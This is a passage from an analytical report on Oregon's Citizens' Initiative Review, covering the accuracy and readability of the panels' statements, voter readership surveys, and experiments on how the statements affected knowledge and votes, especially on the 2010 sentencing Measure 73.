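Six of the nine panels agreed with the voters. Chance could explain the marijuana panel's narrow majority on the losing side, but not the sentencing panel's 21 to 3 vote. If 43 percent of voters oppose a measure, a random panel of 24 will contain 21 or more opponents less than once in 100,000 draws. Either the panelists were unusual from the start or they changed their minds during the week.

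Supporters of publishing the tally can reply that the purpose of a review is to change minds, so the tally should be read as a report of what ordinary people concluded once they were informed, not as a forecast of the vote. This fairly answers anyone who faults the sentencing panel for disagreeing with the electorate, but it doesn't remove the sampling error. A voter who uses the tally to judge what people in general would conclude after studying the measure is still generalising from 24 people, with the same margin of 20 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because panelists talk to each other for days and one persuasive member or irritating advocate can shift several votes.

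For example, the two panels on food labels heard some of the same advocates on similar measures, but one split 11 to 9 against and the other 11 to 9 in favour. If one member of each majority had changed sides, both panels would have tied.

Campaigns can use the panel's vote tally to present its page of reasons as an endorsement. In the 2014 voters' pamphlet, published by the Oregon Secretary of State, at least two arguments from opponents of the open-primary measure cited the panel's 14 to 5 vote. One of them, from two minor parties that the measure threatened, called the panel "impartial" and quoted its criticism of the drafting. A lopsided tally is probably still worth printing, since it is informative and voters may want to know it. For a result like 11 to 9, writing that "the panel was closely divided" would be more honest than reporting a majority and a minority.

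### Accuracy

Gastil and colleagues checked every assertion in the nine statements from 2010 to 2014 against the evidence the panels had heard, the text of the measures and other public facts. On average, 98 percent of the sentences in a statement had no factual or legal problems, and five statements had no problems at all.

Measure 92 scored lowest, at 91.3 percent, which works out to two of its 23 sentences falling short. One was the salmon finding. The other was a finding on costs, which the researchers took to mean that the measure would require labels on food that was *not* genetically engineered. The measure would not have required those labels, but it would have protected sellers from lawsuits if they obtained sworn statements that their food was not knowingly engineered, so the panel had reason to think some of the costs would fall on ordinary food.

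The clearest error was in 2012, when the casino panel told voters that 25 cents of every dollar of private casino revenue would go to the state lottery. The measure's text put the share at 20 cents. All 24 panelists had agreed with the finding, but unanimity is weak protection against a misreading when everyone has worked from the same materials. In Jackson County, the panel warned in its case against the crop ban that the measure would empower people to file "frivolous" lawsuits. The measure let people sue to enforce it, but it gave nobody a right to bring a baseless case, and Oregon law already made people who lost such cases pay the other side's legal fees.

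These scores are good, with two reservations. The research team helped correct the 2010 drafts, so that year's perfect scores partly reflect its own work. Checking accuracy sentence by sentence can also miss a misleading overall impression. The Phoenix panel told voters in one finding that the pension measure would cost taxpayers $350 million, and in the next that it would save them up to $500 million. Each figure had a source, but the panel did not explain why they conflicted, which is what a voter would most need to know. The Jackson County panel's first key finding passed the accuracy check, but it was hardly impartial in describing the ban as protecting family farmers from pollen controlled by "large out-of-state chemical corporations".

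Omissions do not lower the accuracy score either. The researchers separately checked whether each statement covered 15 kinds of content that panelists had discussed in 2010, such as unintended consequences and alternatives to the measure. Coverage rose from 12 of the 15 in 2010 to at least 14 in 2014. The statement on Measure 92 was the least accurate but the only one to cover all 15. The Jackson County panel discussed possible legal grounds for challenging the crop ban but left them out of its statement, and someone later sued on those grounds.

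### Readability

The six statements for Oregon's statewide measures required an average of 12.7 years of schooling to read, according to an index of three standard readability formulas. That is slightly above the level of a student finishing high school.

| Text in the voters' pamphlet | Years of schooling |
|---|---|
| Campaigns' paid arguments | 9.8 |
| Ballot titles | 11.2 |
| Financial estimates | 11.7 |
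| Citizens' Statements | 12.7 |
| Explanatory statements | 14.4 |
| Full text of measures | 17.6 |

The panels wrote more simply than the committees behind the official explanations, but the campaigns wrote the most simply. The panels' statements also exceeded the tenth-grade reading level that Oregon sets as the maximum for state government information. About one Oregon adult in ten lacks basic literacy.

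In an online survey, 68 percent of readers of the open-primary statement and 73 percent of readers of the food-label statement rated them easy to read, though people who struggle with such texts are less likely to have started reading them. Some of the most difficult language was in the introduction, where most of the Oregon statements explained in a single 34-word sentence how the organisers had chosen the panel. For voters who had never heard of the review, that sentence was the main evidence that the people who wrote the statement were voters like themselves.

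## Whether American voters find and read the statement

A little over four in ten Oregon voters have told pollsters that they read at least one Citizens' Statement before voting. The true share is probably lower. Most of those who had not read one had never heard of the review, although the great majority of Oregon voters use the pamphlet that carries its statements.

### How many Oregonians read it

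Gastil and colleagues commissioned phone surveys of likely voters before the 2010, 2012 and 2014 elections. The most useful answers come from people who had already returned their ballots, since nothing they read afterwards could affect their vote. The response rates below come from the presentation *The Citizens' Initiative Review*.

| Oregonians who had already voted | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
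| Read at least one statement | 29% | 43% | 44% |
| Knew of the review but read no statement | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| Did not know of the review | 60% | 48% | 46% |
| Number of people | 68 | 250 | 200 |
| Margin of error, in percentage points | ±12 | ±6 | ±7 |
| Survey's response rate | 9% | 4% | 3% |

The 2010 readership figure comes from only about 20 people who said they had read a statement. Readership probably rose after the first year, but given sampling error in both surveys, the increase could have been anywhere from about 2 to 26 points. The one-point difference between 2012 and 2014 is far too small to count as a change.

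The low response rates are a bigger problem, because a larger sample would not fix them. In 2014, for every person who completed the survey, more than 30 did not. Interviewers never reached most of them, since 55 percent of the eligible voters they did reach finished the interview. The respondents matched the electorate well on party, age, sex and where they lived. But people who agree to answer an election survey probably follow politics more than most, and so are probably more likely to read a page about a ballot measure. If readers were twice as likely as non-readers to take part, a true readership of 28 percent would appear as 44 percent.

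The figures also depend on how researchers count readers. In the 2012 survey, 28 percent of the people who said they had never heard of the review also said they had read its statement. Some may have meant that they hadn't heard of it until they opened the pamphlet, but Gastil and colleagues thought most were mistaken and later counted them all as non-readers. *Evaluation Report on the 2012 Citizens' Initiative Reviews* (Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, 2013), an earlier analysis of the same survey, put readership at 53 percent for the casino statement and 44 percent for the school-funding statement. The summary page of the 2015 report gives 36 percent for 2014 and roughly a quarter for 2012. Published estimates for 2012 therefore range from about a quarter to just over half.

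In 2016, the last year of a statewide review, 43 percent of voters said they had read the statement, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Oregon's Citizen Initiative Review (CIR) on Voter Decisions* (Wubbold, 2018). The share of voters who knew about the review stayed at just over half.

Even the more cautious estimates imply a large audience. About 1.5 million Oregonians voted on the food-label measure in 2014. If 28 percent of them read the pages, which were written by two panels of about 20 people each, that would be about 420,000 readers.

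### Who reads and who does not

In 2014, 56 percent of people who had voted did not read a statement, and most of them had not heard of the review. Among those who had heard of it, 81 percent had read at least one statement, so very few people knew about the statements and chose to ignore them.

Wubbold recommends more promotion through digital media and lessons about the review in Oregon's schools, but such publicity would probably turn far fewer than 81 percent of newly aware voters into readers. Most people learn of the review by coming across it in the pamphlet. When Gastil and colleagues asked voters in 2014 where they had first heard of it, 58 percent named the pamphlet, 17 percent radio or television, 11 percent word of mouth and 8 percent a newspaper. People who discover the review in the pamphlet already have it in front of them, whereas someone who hears about it in an advertisement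 still has to find the page.

Readers of the statement seem to be fairly typical voters. The 2014 survey found no significant differences in awareness or readership by education, income, age, sex or ethnicity. But some of the samples were too small to rule out such differences, and on ethnicity the researchers could only compare white voters with everyone else. In 2012, Knobloch and colleagues found that readers were slightly older and more educated than non-readers. Voters with individualist views were also a little more likely to read the school-funding statement.

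These comparisons include only people willing to answer a survey, so they provide little evidence about voters with almost no interest in politics. Those voters are hard to reach by phone, and a short, plain statement might help them most.

Some voters hear about a statement without reading it. In an online survey of Oregonians in 2014, about a third of respondents said they had discussed what they read in the reviews with other people at least a few times, and another third said they had done so once or twice. Nobody has measured how much of the content people pass on in these conversations.

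### How helpful readers found it

Interviewers asked readers how helpful the statement had been in deciding how to vote on each measure:

| Statement | Very helpful | Somewhat helpful | Made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casinos, 2012 | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| School funding, 2012 | 34% | 39% | 27% |
| Open primaries, 2014 | 14% | 42% | 44% |
| Food labels, 2014 | 13% | 45% | 42% |

Most readers found each statement at least somewhat helpful, but the share who found it very helpful fell by more than half between 2012 and 2014. One possible reason is that a new drafting method in 2014 started from the campaigns' own claims. Voters who had followed the campaigns would already have seen many of these. That year, 33 percent of readers of the open primaries statement and 37 percent of readers of the food labels statement said it gave them no new information.

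Survey ratings, however, give little reason to think that the statements had become worse by 2014. In that year's online survey, 50 percent of respondents rated the open-primary statement good or very good, and 58 percent said the same of the food-label statement. The two statements from 2012 got 44 and 47 percent. This comparison is weak because the ratings of the 2012 statements came from a much smaller group who still remembered them two years later. The 2014 helpfulness figures also combine several surveys, so they are hard to compare with the 2012 figures.

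"Made no difference" is an ambiguous answer. It could come from someone who found the page useless, or who read it with interest and found that it confirmed a decision already made. For example, many voters may have considered the casino measure settled after its sponsors gave up their campaign in October 2012.

Younger voters found the statements more useful. On open primaries, 77 percent of readers under 50 found the statement at least somewhat informative, compared with 60 percent of older readers. Most readers under 50 found the statement on food labels somewhat helpful, while most older readers said it made no difference.

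In 2012, Knobloch and colleagues asked users of the pamphlet how much they trusted four of its parts, and the most common answer for every part was "a little". Voters trusted the Citizens' Statement about as much as the official financial estimate, slightly less on average than the official explanatory statement, and clearly more than the campaigns' paid arguments. Among people with no trust in the paid arguments, 72 percent had at least a little in the Citizens' Statement, so the review reaches some voters who reject campaign material.

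Longer interviews help explain the caution. In 2014 a team from Bentley University watched 40 Oregonians and 20 Coloradans read a statement and talked with each of them for about an hour. Many liked that ordinary people had written it, but they wanted to know who the panelists were, how the organisers had recruited them and what material the panel had used. Some also suspected bias when a key finding reappeared among the arguments for one side. This suggests that the repetition in the 2014 statements made them less credible as well as taking up space.

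### What the pamphlet does

Because Oregonians vote by mail, they can fill in their ballots with the pamphlet beside them. In 2014, 86 percent of those who had already voted said they had used it.

In 2012 surveys, awareness of the review among all likely Oregon voters rose from 43 percent two weeks before the election to 51 percent in the final week. Among people who had already voted, it was 52 percent two weeks out and 53 percent in the final week. Awareness therefore depended much more on whether people had voted than on how long the campaign had been running. Knobloch and colleagues concluded that many Oregonians discover the review while voting.

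Even a good statement is of little use to people who have already voted. One Colorado interviewee read the panel's page on food labels after she had sent in her ballot. She said she would have voted differently if she had seen it first.

But voters may not notice a page printed in the pamphlet. If 86 percent of voters used the pamphlet in 2014 and only 54 percent knew of the review, then at least 32 percent used the pamphlet but missed the review or forgot it. A page is easy to miss in a thick booklet. The Oregon Secretary of State's *Voters' Pamphlet* (2018) had at least 146 pages, 24 of them on a single measure. Making the page easier to find may gain more readers than advertising the review elsewhere.

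### Pilots without a pamphlet

The pilots outside Oregon's statewide programme had to manage without a place in an official guide. In 2014 their organisers relied on websites, direct mail and news coverage. Massachusetts had little money for its 2016 pilot, so students from Tufts, Harvard and Suffolk promoted the statement on social media and to journalists, as Tufts Now's *Demystifying Ballot Initiatives* (2016) describes. Researchers then asked voters in each place whether they had known of the review:

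| Pilot | Subject | Main ways of spreading the statement | Said they knew of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson County, Oregon, 2014 | Engineered crops | Local newspaper, internet | 46% |
| Colorado, 2014 | Food labels | News coverage | 55% |
| Phoenix, 2014 | Pensions | Websites, mail, news coverage | 62% |
| Arizona, 2016 | Marijuana | Internet, news coverage | 78% |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Marijuana | Website, media campaign | 81% |

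Most of these figures are not believable. They would mean that a one-off pilot in Massachusetts was much better known than a review that Oregon had been printing in its official pamphlet for years. In Arizona, 94 percent of those who said they knew of the review also claimed to have read its statement, which would be nearly three-quarters of the people surveyed who had already voted. The researchers doubted the numbers in both *Assessment of the 2016 Arizona Citizens' Initiative Review Pilot on Proposition 205* (Gastil, Reedy and colleagues, 2016) and *Assessment of the 2016 Massachusetts Citizens' Initiative Review Pilot on Question 4* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2016).

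The surveys probably overstated awareness of the review for several reasons. Respondents may have confused it with official voter guides, which also set out arguments for and against each measure. The Colorado question encouraged this confusion because it wrongly placed the statement in the state's guide, the Blue Book. In both 2016 surveys, people who had already voted saw the statement before being asked whether they had known about it. Seeing the statement first cannot be the whole explanation, since 64 percent of Massachusetts respondents who had neither voted nor seen the statement also claimed to know of the review. Many people seem willing to say they are "somewhat aware" of almost anything that sounds plausible.

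In Colorado, only 6 percent of people who had just read the statement in the survey said they had been "very aware" of the review beforehand. The researchers suggested that this figure was more realistic.

The same tendency could inflate Oregon's results. The 2012 phone survey told people that the pamphlet contained a Citizens' Statement before asking whether they knew of the review. But Oregonians had a real page to remember, and the large share who said they had not heard of the review suggests that exaggeration was less common there. A question about an invented review would have given some idea of how many people exaggerated.

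Jackson County offers the most informative comparison. In a mail survey there, awareness of the review was close to the statewide level, but only 18 percent of respondents had read the statement before taking the survey, less than half the share in Oregon's statewide surveys. Nearly nine in ten of those readers had found it in the *Medford Mail Tribune*, which printed the full text. The two kinds of survey differ in method, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the pamphlet adds. Still, it fits the idea that hearing about a review is very different from having its statement at hand. Those who read the statement liked it about as much as readers elsewhere in Oregon did, and 68 percent found it at least somewhat helpful.

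Readers in the 2016 pilots gave even better ratings. In Massachusetts, 32 percent called the statement very helpful and 45 percent somewhat helpful, and in Arizona the figures were 31 and 41 percent. These respondents said they had read the statement before, and they saw it again in the survey. Because so many respondents overstated what they knew, the ratings are better evidence of how people react to a statement they are shown than of what happens in an election.

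Printing a panel's page in an official voter guide might also work less well in other states than it does in Oregon, since it would achieve little where people throw the guide away. The Massachusetts researchers held three focus groups with a total of 30 voters, and quite a few participants either did not know about the state's voter booklet or saw little value in it. One said they might glance at it while paying the bills.

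Massachusetts held a second pilot in September 2018, on limiting the number of patients per nurse. According to Levine's *the Massachusetts Citizens' Initiative Review*, a panel of 20 met for four days at the public library in Watertown, and the organisers put its statement online. The Massachusetts Citizens' Initiative Review's *Citizens' Review Statement of Question 1* (2018) carried a notice that its views were not those of the state or any government agency.

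By early 2017, California had held only a demonstration review, with university students as panelists. The Davenport Institute (2017) helped to organise it because political support for a real review had proved hard to find in so large a state. Pilots in California and the Portland region followed in 2018, but there appear to be no published figures on how many voters knew of either.

Massachusetts came closest to adopting the review permanently. In *How a Citizens' Initiative Review Can Improve Elections*, Gastil described a bill before the state's legislature in 2017 that would have made the review a regular part of statewide votes and, unlike Oregon's law, paid for it from the state budget. Neither that bill nor any similar proposal in the other pilot states appears to have become law.

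## What the statement does to knowledge and votes

People who read a Citizens' Statement learn a little from it. On a typical true-or-false question about the measure, about one reader in ten gives a correct answer that they would not otherwise have given. Researchers know much less about how the statement affects votes. The clearest evidence comes from one Oregon measure in 2010, a popular proposal that passed even though the statement turned many readers against it.

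### Thirteen experiments on what readers learn

Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, pooled survey experiments on 13 reviews held from 2010 to 2018 in Oregon, Arizona, California, Colorado and Massachusetts. They surveyed registered voters in the month before each election and excluded from the analysis anyone who had already seen the statement or the official voter guide. They showed the statement to a random selection of these voters and gave the others the official guide or nothing.

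Everyone then judged whether claims about the measure were true or false and said how sure they were. Confident answers scored +2 if right and −2 if wrong, unsure answers scored +1 or −1, and "don't know" scored 0. The pooled data contain 67,120 scores from 10,872 voters on 82 claims, or about six answers per voter.

The claims were fairly specific. In 2014, for example, Oregonians had to judge the true claim that Measure 92's labelling rules exempted alcohol and restaurant food. In Massachusetts in 2016, 24 percent of people who saw only an official summary knew that the marijuana measure would still ban use in public places. Wubbold reports that 36 percent of those who also saw the statement knew this.

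Across all 13 reviews, the odds of scoring above any given point on the scale were 1.45 times as high for people who saw the statement as for people who did not. The average gain was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.24. With a gain of that size, the average person who saw the statement scores higher than about 57 percent of those who did not, compared with 50 percent if the statement had no effect. Average scores rose in every review except the first, which covered Oregon's sentencing measure.

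The biggest change was in the share of people who were both right and confident. That matters for voting because someone who half-suspects the truth may not act on it. But many readers still missed facts in the statement. In 2016 an Oregon panel studied a business tax expected to raise state revenue by a quarter. Of people who read the ballot title and summary, 7 percent were sure that this was true, and adding the panel's statement raised the figure to just 17 percent.

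The 13 experiments are a slightly incomplete record, although Gastil and colleagues describe their data as covering every review. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) lists the surveys behind the figures, but not Oregon's 2010 marijuana review or the 2014 pension review in Phoenix. The omissions probably don't make the results look better, because the researchers had earlier included Phoenix in a favourable average for 2014.

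### Ten points or sixteen?

The 2023 article gives two different figures for the increase in correct answers. According to one sentence, 44 percent of people who had not seen the statement chose the correct option, compared with "about 60%" of those who had. According to the next, the statement raised correct answers by about 10 percentage points, or 23 percent. A 23 percent increase on 44 percent gives about 54 percent, so the two sentences cannot describe the same comparison.

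The smaller figure fits the main statistical result. Odds of 44 to 56, multiplied by 1.45, correspond to about 53 percent correct.

The larger figure probably comes from comparing everyone who saw a statement with everyone who did not, without adjusting for differences between the ballot measures. Ársælsson and Gastil report models without that adjustment in the supplement to their 2025 article, with about 44 or 45 percent correct without the statement and 58 percent with it. The same comparison also gives a larger gap in average scores, which were 0.21 without the statement and 0.55 with it. That gap is about 0.28 standard deviations, compared with the 0.18 that the researchers got by measuring the effect within each review and averaging.

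Simple pooling can exaggerate the effect because the surveys differed in difficulty and in the share of respondents who saw the statement. If a larger share saw it in the surveys with easier questions, pooling attributes some of the higher scores on those questions to the statement. The 10-point estimate is therefore safer. The same analysis found that wrong answers fell by about 8 points, or 27 percent, so most of the change came from people who would otherwise have answered wrongly, and little came from people who would have answered "don't know".

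### Comparison with the official guide

A voter who skips the statement can still read the state's own description of a measure. Gastil and colleagues had data from some of the reviews to test whether the panel's page did any better:

| Comparison | Correct with the official guide alone | Correct with the statement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement instead of the guide (six reviews) | 44% | 50% | 1.32 |
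| Statement together with the guide (five reviews) | 49% | 60% | 1.62 |

The lower row is more relevant to Oregon, where the statement and the official texts come in the same booklet. In that row, the statement added about 11 points to what people had learned from the guide.

In an earlier experiment in 2012, researchers asked 400 Oregonians ten questions about the school-funding measure. According to the Democracy Fund, people who had read the panel's page answered more questions correctly, on average, than people who had read two pages of paid arguments or the official explanation and cost estimate. On nine of the ten questions, they also did better than people who had read nothing.

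However, these comparisons favoured the statement because, as Ársælsson and Gastil acknowledge, the questions used a limited number of points that appeared in the statements. Only the official summary of Measure 92 mentioned lawsuits over food labels, so a question about them would have favoured the official text. The experiments show that people absorb what panels tell them, but they are weaker evidence that the panels chose the most useful information.

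Voters also answered the questions right after reading, so nobody knows how much they remembered a week later. This matters less in Oregon, where people can vote with the pamphlet beside them.

### Claims on which readers did worse

The effect varied a lot between claims. Of the 82 claims, Gastil and colleagues had enough respondents to test 69 individually for a moderate effect. Readers did significantly better on 33 of them, with an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. On another 33, the difference was not significant. On the remaining three, readers did significantly worse, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations.

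If the statements had no effect on any claim, 69 tests would still produce about two significant losses by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result as the number of tests grows. After the correction, 21 of the gains remained significant and none of the losses did.

There is no firm evidence that any statement misled its readers about a particular fact, but this doesn't prove that all of them were harmless, because the correction makes real effects harder to detect as well as false ones. A statement could do harm by containing an error. A careful reader of the casino panel's page, for example, would have learned the wrong figure for the lottery's share of revenue.

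### Whether partisans learn less

Gastil and his co-authors suspected in 2007 that ideology filters which facts people take in. If it does, a statement should mostly teach people the facts that suit their side. The pooled study tested this by comparing Democrats and Republicans.

Among people who had seen no information, Democrats scored slightly higher, at 0.18 compared with 0.13 on a scale from −2 to +2. Both groups gained about equally from the statement. The ratio of their gains was 1.03, which is indistinguishable from 1.

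An average could still hide opposite changes on different claims if each party learned only what it liked, so the researchers looked separately at 18 claims about food labels in Oregon and Colorado, where their samples were large. Democrats had started out clearly more accurate on three of them. On one of those three, Republicans gained more from the statement than Democrats did, which is the opposite of what partisan filtering would produce. Gastil and colleagues take this as a sign that the statement can prompt people to care about being accurate. One claim is weak evidence for that, especially as the difference was no longer statistically significant after the Holm correction.

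The finding of similar gains is more solid, but it comes from measures on which the parties hardly disagreed about the facts to begin with. The gap between them was 0.05 points, so voters had little partisan reason to resist the information. Gastil and colleagues expect the review to work best where mistaken beliefs have not yet become ideological convictions. Ársælsson and Gastil add that the measures raised mostly technical questions and few moral ones. Nobody has tried the statement on a subject like abortion or immigration, where people may resist a fact because accepting it seems like a concession.

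Hints of such resistance appear even in the existing data. Gastil and Knobloch's (2010) *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* compared how much weight readers gave to the panel's mostly critical findings on longer prison sentences. Among readers who had opposed the measure in August, 46 percent called the findings very important to their decision, as did 21 percent of those who had supported it.

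### Trust and background

The review is supposed to work as an information proxy, so voters have to trust it. Gastil and colleagues measured respondents' faith in deliberation by asking whether they agreed with three statements, such as that people who strongly disagree "can make sound decisions if they sit down and talk". Those with more faith gained more from the page (an odds ratio of 1.22), but others gained too.

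This is good news for organisers, who cannot count on a trusting public. But it is only indirect evidence about trust in the review, because the questions were about conversation in general and did not mention the panel. Respondents also already differed in their faith in conversation before the survey, so some other trait, such as patience with reading, might explain the difference.

Ársælsson and Gastil reanalyzed the same data in 2025 to see who benefited most. They expected smaller gains among women, young people, and people with less schooling or little interest in politics, but found none of these differences. People who had never been to college learned as much from the statements as graduates did, even though some statements are hard to read.

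The gains were somewhat smaller for Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents than for white ones. Seeing the statement raised the share of confident right answers by about 10 points among white respondents and 7 among Hispanic respondents. Differences in prior knowledge or in faith in deliberation did not explain the gap. Ársælsson and Gastil suggest that members of minorities may doubt that a panel of two dozen, most of them white, has considered people like them. But the statement does not give the panelists' ethnicity, so readers would have to guess it or infer it from the wording.

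The evidence for an ethnic gap is also weaker than the article implies. The three differences have p-values between 0.025 and 0.034, and none would remain significant after the Holm correction that the 2023 study used. All three point in the same direction, so the gap is worth testing with larger samples. People in middle income brackets also gained slightly more than richer and poorer people, which no obvious theory predicts.

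### Measure 73 and the vote

A statement's effect on knowledge is easier to test than its effect on votes, because knowledge questions have right answers. The best test of the effect on votes comes from Measure 73, the 2010 sentencing initiative. Polls in September found 67 to 73 percent support for the measure, but the panel opposed it 21 to 3.

The majority told voters that longer mandatory sentences had "little or no effect" as a deterrent and that the measure would cost $238 million over ten years. According to the Citizens' Initiative Review collection, the majority also warned that prosecutors would gain power and judges would lose it, so people might accept plea bargains whether or not they were guilty.

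In the last weeks of the campaign, Gastil and Knobloch ran an online experiment with people who had neither voted nor opened the pamphlet. They divided them at random into four groups, each with a different text to read, and then asked how they planned to vote:

| What the group saw | Planned to vote yes, among those with a preference | Ready to say yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 56% |
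| The secretary of state's introductory letter | 66% | 56% |
| The official summary and cost estimate | 66% | 74% |
| The Citizens' Statement | 40% | 45% |

The statement cut support by more than 25 points and turned a large majority for the measure into a majority against it. With 431 respondents, a difference that big is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the headline figure leaves out people who had not made up their minds, and the statement increased their number. Applying the table's percentages to each whole group gives rough estimates. In the two control groups, about 38 percent were ready to vote yes, 18 percent were ready to vote no, and 44 percent were unsure. Among people who read the statement, about 18 percent were ready to vote yes, 27 percent were ready to vote no, and 55 percent were unsure. Support fell by about 20 points, but firm opposition rose by only about half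 as much. Many of the unsure may have been leaning towards no, since *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making* (Gastil 2017) reports that the statement doubled the number of people at least leaning against the measure.

The official text had the opposite effect on certainty. Two-thirds of the people who read it felt they knew enough to vote well, compared with fewer than half of those who read the statement or nothing relevant. A short neutral summary may make a measure seem simple, while a page of conflicting arguments makes it look harder. Feeling less sure might be the right response to a measure with hidden costs, but it is an awkward result for a document meant to help people decide.

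The effect also depended on where people had started. Gastil and Knobloch had asked some of the respondents about the measure in August:

- Of those who opposed it then, 93 percent still did, whatever they read.
- Of those who supported it, 71 percent stayed with it after reading the statement, compared with 88 percent in the other groups.
- Of those who had been undecided and now had a preference, 78 percent opposed it after reading the statement, compared with 47 percent in the other groups.

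A useful source of information should have this effect if people weigh it against what they already think. The effect also suggests that a statement will matter most on obscure measures, where many voters have no opinion when the pamphlet arrives.

Some of the statement's persuasive effect may have come from the panel's lopsided vote. The page included both the tally and the arguments, so the experiment could not separate their effects. But in a phone survey in the final week, more than half of the people who had read a statement in the pamphlet could not say which side the panel had taken. Most of those who tried to recall the result got it wrong, and a majority said it had made no difference to them.

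### What the phone survey adds

Using the same phone survey, Gastil and Knobloch compared pamphlet users who had chosen to read the statement with those who had not, adjusting for sex, age, income, education, political knowledge and relevant values. Readers' odds of supporting Measure 73 were 0.22 times those of non-readers.

That agrees with the experiment, but the estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only 114 people. The confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.89. At those limits, a voter who would otherwise have had a 60 percent chance of supporting the measure would have a 7 or 57 percent chance after reading the page.

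Readers may also have differed from non-readers in ways the survey did not capture. In 2010, 65 percent of voters aged 40 or under had heard of the review by the time they voted, compared with 27 percent of those over 60. The researchers could adjust for age but not for a cautious temperament, which might lead someone both to read more of the pamphlet and to vote no.

The results for the medical marijuana measure, which the panel had narrowly favoured, give some reason to worry about this. Readers were more likely than non-readers to believe four claims that favoured the measure, such as that the program would pay for itself. Yet they were much less likely to support it (odds ratio 0.17). Perhaps the panel's doubts about regulation outweighed the favourable facts, or perhaps sceptical people were more likely to read the page. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

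Readers also picked up at least one claim that the panel had not properly established: that current law forced many patients to buy on the black market. Gastil and Knobloch call the claim a modest exaggeration.

In 2010 the researchers described the survey as "unambiguous evidence" that reading the statements reduced support. The peer-reviewed version, *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018), is more careful. It reports that in the Measure 73 experiment, reading the statement changed people's vote intentions, their knowledge and how they traded off competing values. The experiment deserves more weight than the phone survey, which the paper describes as showing a parallel association with votes but "some mixed findings".

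### Why the two studies disagree about knowledge

The 2018 article reports that the Measure 73 statement changed what readers knew, but the pooled study found that it was the only one of 13 statements that did not increase knowledge. Both seem to have used the same online survey. The 2023 article reports the null result but does not explain the conflict.

One possible reason is that the pooled study averaged over all the claims about a measure. If readers did better on some claims and worse on others, the average would hardly move, though a study of the individual claims would show changes. In the phone survey, for instance, 61 percent of non-readers rejected the claim that longer mandatory sentences have little or no deterrent effect, compared with 41 percent of readers. Even a 20-point difference on one claim could disappear in an average.

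The scoring might also partly explain the result, because someone who goes from being sure of a right answer to being fairly sure loses a point. This statement made people less certain about their votes, and it may have made them less certain about their beliefs too.

It is also not always clear which answers count as correct. Anyone can check whether a measure covers restaurant food by reading it, but research on how prison sentences affect crime is disputed. Readers of the statement became more likely to accept both that mandatory minimums have no proven deterrent effect and that they reduce violent crime by keeping offenders locked up. Both claims can be true, but a reader might well hesitate between them in a true-or-false test.

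In American experiments with published results, the statement that moved votes the most was also the one with no measurable average gain in knowledge. Evidently a statement can change someone's vote without making them better informed across the board, and one new and relevant consideration may be enough to do it.

Gastil doubts that anyone could show whether the new votes were better. That would require someone who could judge political decisions better than the voters, and a society with such a judge would hardly need elections. Researchers can at most check whether people's factual beliefs became more accurate and whether their choices fit their own values more closely. He thinks the Measure 73 statement helped with both, although the pooled result now casts doubt on the gain in accuracy.

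### Votes in later reviews

Since 2010 the American research has concentrated on knowledge, and the pooled study did not analyse votes. Trials in Switzerland found no effect on how people voted. One strong result on a single ballot measure is a poor basis for predicting the next, particularly when that panel was so one-sided. A statement from a panel that splits 11 to 9 sways readers much less.

Some surveys asked whether the statement made people more likely to vote on the measure instead of skipping it. In Oregon in 2014, about four in ten people who saw the statement during the survey said it did. In Massachusetts in 2016, 38 percent said it made them more likely to vote on the marijuana question, and 4 percent said less likely. Wubbold treats such answers as a sign that the review can reduce skipping, but they are weak evidence because people like to say they will vote.

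A 2008 experiment with real ballots gives a reason for doubt. A political committee mailed its own guides on Oregon's ballot measures in an experiment that randomly assigned precincts and covered about 320,000 registered voters. The guides changed how people voted on initiatives but had no effect on how many people left the initiatives blank. The comparison is imperfect because the guides came from a campaign rather than a citizens' panel.

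Oregon could test the review in the same way. Leaving the statement out of some precincts' pamphlets would be hard to defend, but organisers could send postcards about the statement to households in randomly chosen precincts and then compare the official results with those from other precincts. That would measure actual votes, including those of the many people who never answer surveys.

### From readers to the whole electorate

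The effect on the electorate depends on how many people read the statement as well as on what each reader gains. Take the 44 percent readership that *The Citizens' Initiative Review* gives for 2014. If each reader's chance of a right answer rises by 10 percentage points and nobody else learns anything, the gain for the electorate is

0.44 × 10 = 4.4 percentage points.

On a typical claim, the share of all voters who know the answer would rise from about 44 percent to a little over 48 percent. With 1.5 million people voting, as in 2014, about 66,000 more would know the right answer. Organisers later estimated that a single review would cost $75,000 to $80,000, which is little more than a dollar for each of those additional voters.

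The gain falls to 2.8 points with the more cautious readership estimate of 28 percent. However, the calculation does not include people who hear about the findings from a reader.

It also assumes that voters who open the pamphlet at home learn as much as people in an experiment, but they could learn more or less. Survey participants see the text on screen just before they answer the questions. A voter at home may skim it between two other measures or read only the side they already favour, so the experiments might overstate how much voters learn in an election.

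The survey results might also understate the statement's effect. Some respondents click past the material they are shown, but their answers still count towards the average for the group that saw the statement. Voters who choose to read it have a decision to make, which gives them some reason to pay attention. In 2010, readers recalled spending an average of 11 minutes on the panel's page for each measure, compared with three to six minutes on any other section of the pamphlet. People are bad at estimating reading time, but these readers probably did more than skim the page.

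The experiments also exclude anyone who has already read the guide or the statement. A few days before an election, the people who remain are disproportionately those who would never have read either, so researchers are measuring the statement's effect on people unlike its usual readers. The 2025 analysis found similar gains at every level of political interest, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

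Gastil and Knobloch estimated that support for Measure 73 was 66 percent among voters unaware of the statement, 50 percent among those who had partly considered it and 35 percent among those who had read it thoroughly. The same multiplication, with these groups weighted at 60, 20 and 20 percent, gives the actual result of 57 percent. If the statement explains the whole difference between the groups, it lowered support by about 9 points. Similar figures for the marijuana measure imply a loss of about 3 points. On these estimates, neither outcome would have been different without the statement. Gastil and Knobloch called their numbers "plausible approximations" and chose them to fit the election results, so the match does not confirm them.

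### Measure 92 and 837 votes

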